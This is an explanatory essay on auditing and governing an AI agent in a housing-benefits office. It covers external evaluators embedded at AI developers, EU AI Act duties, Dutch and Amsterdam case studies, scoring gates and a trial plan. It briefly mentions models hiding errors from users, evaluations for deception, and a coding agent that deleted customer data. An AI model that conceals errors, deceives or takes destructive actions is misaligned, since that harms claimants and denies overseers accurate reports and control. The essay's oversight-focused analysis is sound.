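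The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The problems included poor control over how an algorithm performed, possible bias, and weak protection against data leaks and unauthorised access. An audit of accuracy alone would have missed several of these. The auditors did not choose the nine at random, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms were deficient.

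The auditors also noticed that withdrawing an algorithm has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using its algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An office that may have to switch off its agent therefore needs a plan for doing the work without it.

The audit ended in non-binding recommendations to ministers and Parliament. Later evidence suggests that progress was limited. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed about half of them for risks, and only 5 per cent were in the official register of algorithms. These figures show that publishing good requirements does not ensure that departments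 apply them, but they cover a different set of systems, so they do not show whether the six organisations fixed their problems.

The 2022 audit predates language-model agents. An auditor of the benefits agent would also need the records of its individual runs.

### What developers let outsiders see

A deployer has reason to doubt that the company behind its model has arranged enough outside testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no public information about testing by outsiders. Some of these developers may have done tests without publishing them, but a deployer cannot rely on results it has not seen.

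Since then, two leading developers have let outside researchers work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, which means that they should own no shares in the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

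The published terms of two of these arrangements differ considerably:

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | Six staff; METR took no payment for its first report | OpenAI approves each person; Transluce takes no payment |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
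| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and forbids results on internal-only models |
| Who receives the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions; a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic has the right to redact some sensitive findings. Both are correct, and METR's first report shows how much redactions can matter.

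For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning behind the conclusion.

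OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he too offered "employee-like access". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Transluce can request more access and will report publicly what OpenAI granted and refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that placed six people at OpenAI for four months. They too may publicly explain the limits of their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can publish what employees reveal in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

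According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an employee not on an approved list can approach Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement could deter someone with bad news. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

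Both programmes are voluntary, so either company could end its own. Illinois will remove some of that choice in 2028, when annual independent audits of large frontier developers begin under its law SB 315. The law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Why these checks do not cover the benefits office

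None of these evaluators will examine the office's housing files. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its models, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Like a benchmark score, an excellent result for a model would not show how well the office had set up its agent.

Apollo Research makes a similar point about developers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. At the benefits office, those controls include database permissions, the 10 per cent rule and the appeals process, and the developer may never have seen any of them.

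A developer's audit can still help the office choose what to test. If an evaluator found that a model often hides errors from users, the office should test for that on its own cases. It should also ask its suppliers to pass on such findings, because a fault in a model can affect every deployer at once.

### Which EU AI Act duties apply

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, and most of the rules that matter to the benefits office have not started:

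| Start | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including decisions on essential public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

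From December 2027, a public body that uses a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell people that it contributes to decisions about them. Before first using the system, the body will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It will also have to register its use of the system in an EU database.

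These duties will give outsiders more to examine, but the Act lets providers of systems that assess entitlement to benefits check their own compliance without an outside certifier. The benefits office therefore has to arrange an independent audit itself, both before and after 2027. Data protection law already applies, so the delay is no reason to postpone the rest of the assessment.

### Confidentiality, cost and dependence on clients

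Deployers often object that outside reviewers would see confidential information. Some of it does deserve protection. For example, an auditor should keep a housing file in her working papers only if she needs it. But deployers can sometimes show reviewers information that they have good reason to withhold from the public, such as fraud signals.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. On 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that these reasons justified withholding the material from publication, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential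 copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, though a company may reasonably want to know who will read the copy and how they will protect it. The benefits office can settle this in advance by having its auditor write two versions of each report. The full version would go to a body with authority over the office. The public version would omit personal data and security details, and the auditor would state what she had left out and whether it affected her conclusions.

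Cost is a stronger objection to audits for deployers that handle few cases. Suppose an annual audit takes 30 days at £800 a day, or £24,000. For the benefits office, which reviews 120,000 cases a year, that is 20p per case. If 180 households a year wrongly lose one payment of £640 without the office noticing, they lose £115,200 in total. An audit will not find all of those errors, but it does not need to find many to be worth the money. A charity that handles 500 cases a year would pay £48 per case for the same audit. It could share an auditor with similar charities, or limit the audit to the actions that could do most harm.

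The hardest problem is that reviewers depend on the organisations they review. A commissioned auditor wants next year's contract, a pressure METR avoids by refusing payment. But METR still needs access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future. One of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

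Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, firmly concludes that it is not. He argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Accountants with such ties, he argues, would have to withdraw from an audit. His point about authority is hard to dispute. His doubts about independence look somewhat weaker since November, because METR told the public about the redactions even though it had something to lose. Even a candid reviewer may be unable to make anyone act, however, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

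A useful test of a reviewer's independence is to ask what they would lose by reporting something embarrassing to the deployer. If they would lose money or access, someone other than the deployer should control that money or access.

### A plan for the benefits office

The council already has an audit committee, whose members do not run the benefits office. Suppose it agrees to appoint the auditor and to pay her from the council's central budget. The office could then adopt this plan:

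| Outside body | Task | Access | Publication | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | Review the agent before launch, every year, and after a major change | All audit records, the agent's configuration, and cases that she selects | Full report to the committee; public version within 30 days | The head of the office replies in public within 30 days |
| Data protection authority | Advise before launch if the office cannot reduce a high risk | The office's data protection impact assessment | As the authority decides | The office waits for the advice and follows any order |
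| City ombudsman | Hear complaints from anyone affected, including landlords | The files and run records for each complaint | Annual summary | The office replies within 14 days |
| Public register | Let outsiders find the agent and question its use | Purpose, rules, data, suppliers, error rates and audit reports | Always public | The office updates the entry before each major change |

The auditor should serve a single three-year term, so that the hope of renewal doesn't influence her. The committee should be able to dismiss her only for reasons that it publishes. She should not work for the office or its suppliers in the two years before her term or the two years after it.

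She must also choose the cases herself, since an office that chose them could leave out the awkward ones. Each year she could draw 90 suspensions at random from about 4,800 and check them against the original evidence. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 22 hours. If 5 per cent of all suspensions were wrong, the chance that her sample contained no errors would be about 1 per cent.

The plan needs a rule for what happens next, agreed before anyone knows the results. Suppose the committee pauses the agent's right to propose suspensions whenever the auditor finds three or more wrongful ones among the 90. At a true error rate of 5 per cent, this rule would trigger a pause 83 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, it would do so 6 per cent of the time. A stricter rule would pause a good agent more often. A single error with very serious consequences should also trigger a pause.

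During a pause, the IT department would withdraw the agent's credential for proposing suspensions, and the office would use the simple script that compares declared income with the register. Caseworkers would have to investigate the remaining cases themselves. A council that cannot manage without its agent will find reasons to ignore the auditor, so the office should rehearse a pause once a year.

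Supplier contracts also have to support the plan. The company that maintains the harness should give the auditor its configuration and change history, and the company that runs the model should state which version handled each case. Both may ask the auditor to keep trade secrets out of the public report, but they should not be able to remove findings. If a supplier refuses these terms, the office should look for another before it connects the agent to live files.

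## Whether to assess both sets together, and how to decide

There are three reasons to assess the engineering and governance criteria together. An agent can pass one set and fail the other. Some criteria depend on criteria in the other set. Some criteria also conflict, so if an organisation's IT department assesses the engineering criteria and its lawyers assess the governance criteria without comparing results, they may undo each other's work.

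### The case for assessing both sets together

Real cases fit the claim that either set can fail alone only roughly:

| | Governance criteria met | Governance criteria not met |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering criteria met | Three of the nine Dutch algorithms, judged by the auditors' basic requirements | Perplexity's shopping assistant, perhaps |
| Engineering criteria not met | PocketOS's coding agent, roughly | Robodebt |

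Neither of the two cases is a clear example of one set of criteria failing alone. PocketOS was entitled to use a coding agent on its own systems, but the deletion also harmed its customers' customers. Amazon objected to the presence of Perplexity's assistant, not to its mistakes, but no court has issued a final ruling on who is right.

Amsterdam's Smart Check is more instructive, although it was a scoring model, not an agent. The city wanted it to flag welfare applications that needed investigation, so that investigators could check fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare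 fraud algorithm* reports that in the 2023 live pilot, investigations mostly increased, the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed, and the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. The city shelved it that November.

Good governance paperwork therefore did not predict whether the system would work. But Smart Check is not a clear example of this either, because the council representing benefit recipients had asked the city to stop. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

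There is less evidence of systems that work well but should not exist, perhaps partly because they make few errors for journalists to find. Nobody has measured how often a system fails one set of criteria but meets the other, so this part of the argument shows only that such failures are possible.

A stronger reason to assess both sets together is that the criteria depend on each other, which affects every agent. The benefits office can restore payments after an error in the income register only if lineage records show which payments the error affected. It can give a claimant a true explanation only if the audit records contain one. The engineering criteria also depend on the governance criteria, because a reliability tester needs to know which rule the city has lawfully adopted before she can judge whether an answer is correct.

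The two sets of criteria can conflict, as when detailed logs work against data minimisation. They also conflict when a privacy team limits the agent to six fields and a reliability team, finding that the agent misses notes about back pay, asks for the whole file again. Staged access solves this problem, but only someone who sees both sets of results would think of it. A fix can also cause problems within one set. Lighthouse Reports found that when Amsterdam adjusted Smart Check to treat nationalities more equally, the model became less fair to full-time parents.

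### What evaluations of agents measure

Deployers will find little published evidence on both sets. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, screened 138 papers on evaluating agents and reviewed the 84 that met their criteria. The papers date from January 2023 to April 2025.

| What the paper measured | Share of the 84 papers |
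|---|---|
| Technical performance, such as task success or speed | 83 per cent |
| Safety and governance | 53 per cent |
| Human factors, such as trust or ease of use | 30 per cent |
| Economic effects | 30 per cent |
| Both technical performance and human factors | 15 per cent |
| Anything over a longer period | 5 per cent |

The 53 per cent figure probably overstates the attention to governance, because a paper counted if it analysed failure rates or recovery from errors, which are engineering matters. The checklist did not ask whether the deployer had the authority to use the agent, or whether anyone could appeal.

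The shares are also approximate. The review reports technical measures in 96 per cent of academic papers and 87 per cent of industry papers, but in 83 per cent overall. An overall share must lie between the shares of the two groups it combines, so the figures probably come from different sets of papers.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also argue that this imbalance leads to failed deployments, but their evidence for this claim is weaker. One of their examples is McDonald's drive-through system, which added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. Several of their other examples are chatbots or diagnostic tools, not agents.

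Researchers have since paid more attention to safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies 40 agent safety benchmarks published up to March 2026. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that evaluation has moved beyond task completion but is still only weakly connected to where an organisation places its controls and what evidence remains afterwards. Large gaps remain even on the engineering side. In *AgentStripes* (2026), Naik, Poudel and colleagues used keywords to classify 103 benchmarks and found that 8 dealt with authorisation, 11 with consequential actions and 3 with the security of an agent's memory.

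Some of the imbalance is unavoidable because no benchmark can test a particular city's appeals procedure or legal powers. A deployer therefore has to produce most of the governance evidence itself, however good the published tests become.

### Does working at all come first?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI ethics often skip whether a product works. They narrowed a database of more than 800 incidents to 283 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They argue that people can weigh a system's benefits against its drawbacks only if it works, and that existing consumer law often applies when it doesn't.

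Smart Check supports this view. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019 and spent years on consultation, bias tests and safeguards for a system that turned out to be little better than the city's caseworkers. One warning sign was visible in the training data before the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data was likely to flag too many people.

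But Raji and colleagues' idea of a working system includes part of what governance criteria cover, because they class the lack of a functioning appeals process as an engineering failure. In Idaho, a seriously flawed algorithm cut disabled people's support, and the officials who heard appeals considered it "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result". Raji and colleagues also selected cases in which the technology failed, so their sample cannot show how often working systems do harm.

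The objection is best treated as advice about the order of work. Once the office has confirmed its legal power, it should quickly test the agent on closed cases before spending months designing notices and appeals for a system that may be useless.

### Do governance criteria invite box-ticking?

Another objection is that nobody can measure legitimacy or recourse as precisely as accuracy, so organisations will fill in forms instead. Smart Check again gives critics some support. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms (Algorithm Register), lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. Although the system is out of use, the entry still states that it is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating.

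However, engineering results are less reliable than they look. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that current evaluations of agents give useful direction but are less precise than they appear. For example, Naik and colleagues used language models to rate how well 30 public agent projects were built, on an eight-level scale. When a second panel of models saw the same evidence, 27 of the 30 projects received the same level, but when the evidence also changed, only 11 of 22 did, which is no better than chance.

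Several governance criteria are also easy to measure, including how many days the office takes to restore a payment and what share of claimants understand a notice. Legitimacy does not need a score, since it depends on whether the office has a statute, an agreement and an adopted rule.

Box-ticking is a real danger for both sets, because a supplier's manual is as easy to file as an ethics form. Naik and colleagues deal with this by recording how good a safeguard is separately from how strong the evidence for it is. The benefits office could adapt their scale:

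| Strength of evidence | Permissions | Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Described | The manual states that the agent cannot delete files | The policy lets a reviewer restart a payment |
| Built | The agent's database account has no right to delete | The reviewer's account can restart payments |
| Demonstrated | An engineer tried to delete a file with the agent's credential and failed | Staff restored the payment in 20 practice appeals |
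| Independently tested | The outside auditor repeated the attempt | The auditor repeated the appeals with cases she chose |

The office should not let the agent affect anyone's payment on the strength of descriptions alone.

### Low-stakes agents and separate specialists

An agent that books meeting rooms does not need a full assessment, but an assessor has to ask a few governance questions to find out that the stakes are low: whether the agent uses sensitive data, whether it can affect anyone outside the organisation, and whether it can do anything that staff could not undo the same day. If the answer to all three is no, the assessor can write a one-page record and end the assessment there.

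Skipping these questions is risky because some tools look harmless but aren't. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues cite New York's MyCity chatbot, which gave businesses general information but also told employers they could fire workers for reporting harassment.

Monitoring can also be lighter for low-stakes agents. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, propose that a failed check on an informal agent should only notify its owner. If staff rely on the agent for recurring work, a failure should also alert an administrator and may suspend the agent's use.

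The last objection to joint assessment is that specialists work better separately. A database engineer should not interpret benefits law, and a lawyer who works closely with engineers may come to trust their judgement too much. None of the research described above compares joint assessments with separate ones, so the case for joint assessment rests only on the dependencies and conflicts between the criteria.

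A joint assessment does not require everyone to do the same work, though. The specialists can share one description of the agent and one set of test runs. The 500 reliability runs, for example, also show which fields the agent read. Each specialist should write down her findings before seeing the others', so that nobody defers too early. They should then meet to look for conflicts, and one named official should make the decision.

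### Why an average can hide a failure

Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on eight criteria and 0.1 on recourse. Its average is (8 × 0.95 + 0.1) ÷ 9, or 0.86. If the pass mark is 0.8, the agent passes, although a claimant who loses her rent money through an error has almost no way to get it back. With nine equal weights, a zero on one criterion lowers the average by at most 0.11. A geometric mean, which low scores reduce more, is still 0.74.

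Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a weighted average of four scores:

*U* = 0.3*T* + 0.25*H* + 0.2*R* + 0.25*C*

*T* stands for technical performance, *H* for human factors, *R* for stability over time and *C* for fit with the context. In the paper's example, an agent with 0.9 for *T* and 0.2 for both *H* and *R* gets only 0.55 overall, which exposes the weakness that a purely technical score would hide. The paper doesn't give a value for *C*, but it would have to be 0.76. The formula still lets strengths offset failures. An agent that scored zero on human factors and perfectly on everything else would get 0.75.

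A gate is a criterion that an agent must meet regardless of its other results. If the gate for recourse is 0.7, the agent with an average of 0.86 fails. A criterion should be a gate if the law requires it, or if failing it could cause harm that good results elsewhere would not repair. The office can still use an average to choose between agents that pass every gate.

Gates also have problems. Naik and colleagues combine a weighted score with gates. On the score alone, 19 of their 30 projects would have reached level three or four. With the gates, only one was confirmed at level two and none went higher. However, projects needed evidence from actual runs to exceed level two, and the researchers did not collect any.

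The position of the gates mattered more than the weights. In 2,000 random variations of the weights and other scoring settings, the final level changed for at most one project. When the researchers relaxed the safety gate by one step, the level changed for 13 projects. They set the gates by their own judgement and have not validated them. They also changed a rule about missing evidence after seeing the first results. The benefits office should set its gates before testing, and record who chose each one and why.

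Missing evidence needs its own label. For 12 of the 30 projects, the models could not determine the level because they did not have the necessary files. The office should likewise use three results: met, not met and not shown. An untested appeals route may work, but the agent should not have any power that depends on it until someone has tested it.

Too many gates can also block good agents. If each of nine independent tests wrongly fails a good agent 5 per cent of the time, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least one. A failed gate should therefore usually lead to investigation, repair and a new test on fresh cases. Repeating the same test until the agent passes would prove very little.

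### Five possible decisions

An assessor who can only approve or reject an agent will be under pressure to approve one that is nearly good enough. Five outcomes give her more room:

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The deployer lacks the legal power, or no realistic redesign would prevent serious harm |
| Redesign | The agent fails a gate, but the fault has a known remedy |
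| Read-only use | The agent is useful without changing anything, and the deployer can justify what it reads |
| Limited trial | The agent meets the gates in tests, but nobody knows how it will perform with live cases and busy staff |
| Full use | The trial met targets set in advance, and the deployer can monitor the agent and manage without it |

The decision can differ for each action, and a refusal need not be permanent. Dayos, the automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, does not currently let its agent make security changes but plans to reconsider as safeguards improve.

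IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, by limiting who uses them, which tools they have or which systems they can reach. In October 2025, Singapore's government technology agency applied all three limits to coding agents, giving them only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending the agents to other agencies.

In Amsterdam's pilot, Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. A trial should leave some randomly chosen cases to the old method. It also needs an end date and a rule for stopping early, or it can turn into full use without anyone deciding that it should. Amsterdam did do the most important thing, which was to stop when the results were poor.

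### When to assess the agent again

Naik and colleagues tie each result to one version of an agent, so a new release cancels it. Results from test runs also lapse when the supplier changes the underlying model, and every result needs renewing after 12 months. This is stricter than the approach IMDA recommends, in which a minor change gets a lighter review. The office could combine the two:

| Change | What to assess again |
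|---|---|
| New model or harness | Reliability, over-reading and attempts at forbidden actions |
| Reworded instructions | A standard set of cases; everything about suspensions if the wording affects them |
| New tool, permission or data source | Permissions, data minimisation and lineage |
| An action that no longer needs approval | Every gate for that action |
| New purpose or new group of affected people | Legitimacy first, then all other criteria |
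| New law or benefit rule | Legal power, the answer key and the notices |
| Serious error, or a sudden change in overrides or appeals | The criterion that failed and those that depend on it |
| Twelve months without a full assessment | Everything |

An agent can also get worse without being edited, because a permission expires, a document index goes out of date, or the person responsible changes jobs. Levy and Berger describe a legal department at an aerospace company that had built its own agent and used it for sensitive work. When asked, nobody could say how the staff would notice if it stopped working properly.

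Levy and Berger's remedy is a short list of conditions that software checks on a schedule. Each morning, the benefits office could check that the income register returns the expected fields, that the agent still gets the right answer on a few closed cases, and that the official responsible for the agent is still in the job. Levy and Berger have tried their checking tool on only six scenarios, all written by them, so the office should not assume such checks will catch most faults.

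### The verdict on the benefits agent

Suppose the office has now narrowed its stated purpose, an official has adopted the 10 per cent threshold, and the national agency has agreed to the agent's queries. The council has also appointed the outside auditor. The results for suspension proposals are then:

| Criterion | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Legal power, specific purpose, agreements and an adopted rule | Met |
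| Reliability | At most 1 per cent of proposals wrongful, with 95 per cent confidence | Not met: about 5 per cent |
| Permissions | The agent cannot combine uncontrolled documents, sensitive data and automatic action | Not met in the original design |
| Data minimisation | No field read without a reason recorded in advance | Not met in the original design |
| Lineage | Staff can find every copy of a planted wrong income | Not shown |
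| Auditability | An outsider can reconstruct 20 suspensions from the records | Not shown |
| Explainability | Nine in ten test readers know which figure to question and how | Not met: 14 of 20 |
| Recourse | Staff restore the payment within a week in every practice appeal | Not shown |
| External oversight | An auditor whom the office cannot dismiss, and a rule for pausing the agent | Met |

The office should not let the agent propose suspensions for now. Caseworkers caught only 5 of 20 planted errors, so their approval would not make up for the agent's 5 per cent error rate. The agent should not update records either. It mishandled 14 per cent of test cases, and the office's lawyers have not confirmed that software may change a record without an officer's approval.

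The simple script already finds 360 of the 400 cases that the agent would have proposed for suspension, but unlike the agent, it cannot read a note that explains a sudden rise in income. The best use for the agent is therefore to look for reasons not to suspend. In the 1,000 cases a month where declared income conflicts with the register, the agent could search recent case notes for back pay, overtime or a bonus, and show the caseworker the relevant passage.

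This reverses the effect of many mistakes. If the agent misses a note, the caseworker is no worse off than without the agent, provided she does not take the lack of a finding as proof that there is no explanation. She should therefore record her own view before she sees the agent's findings. A false explanation could still let an overpayment continue, but that is the less harmful mistake.

The redesigned agent would have read-only access to the six basic fields and, in these 1,000 cases, to recent notes. A separate component would read uploaded documents, and the agent would keep no memory between cases. Before the trial, an engineer should demonstrate these limits, and an outsider should check that the log records what the agent read and what it showed to caseworkers. The office also has to improve its notice and test its appeals route, but it would owe claimants both even without an agent.

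The financial case is weak. If the agent saved five minutes per case, it would save 1,000 hours a year, worth £25,000 at £25 an hour. That is barely more than the £24,000 cost of the audit, before any payment to the suppliers. The better argument is that the agent could prevent wrongful suspensions. Suppose caseworkers miss an innocent explanation in 18 of the script's 360 cases each month. If the agent revealed 5 of those explanations a month, 60 more households a year would keep their rent money.

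The office should test that in a trial. Caseworkers would receive the agent's findings in a random half of the cases, and a second caseworker would check every proposed suspension before a payment stopped. After three months, the office might see 20 wrong decisions with the agent and 27 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a year, the same rates would give 78 and 108, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. The trial should therefore run for a year, with a review every three months. The trial should stop at once if the agent bypasses its read-only access, and stop at a review if the half with the agent has at least 15 more wrong decisions than the other half.

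If the agent makes no clear difference after a year, the office should keep the script and switch the agent off. If it helps, the office can use it fully in this read-only role. Letting it propose suspensions would need a separate decision. Every gate in the table would have to be met, and the agent would have to make about 300 new proposals from closed cases without a wrongful one.
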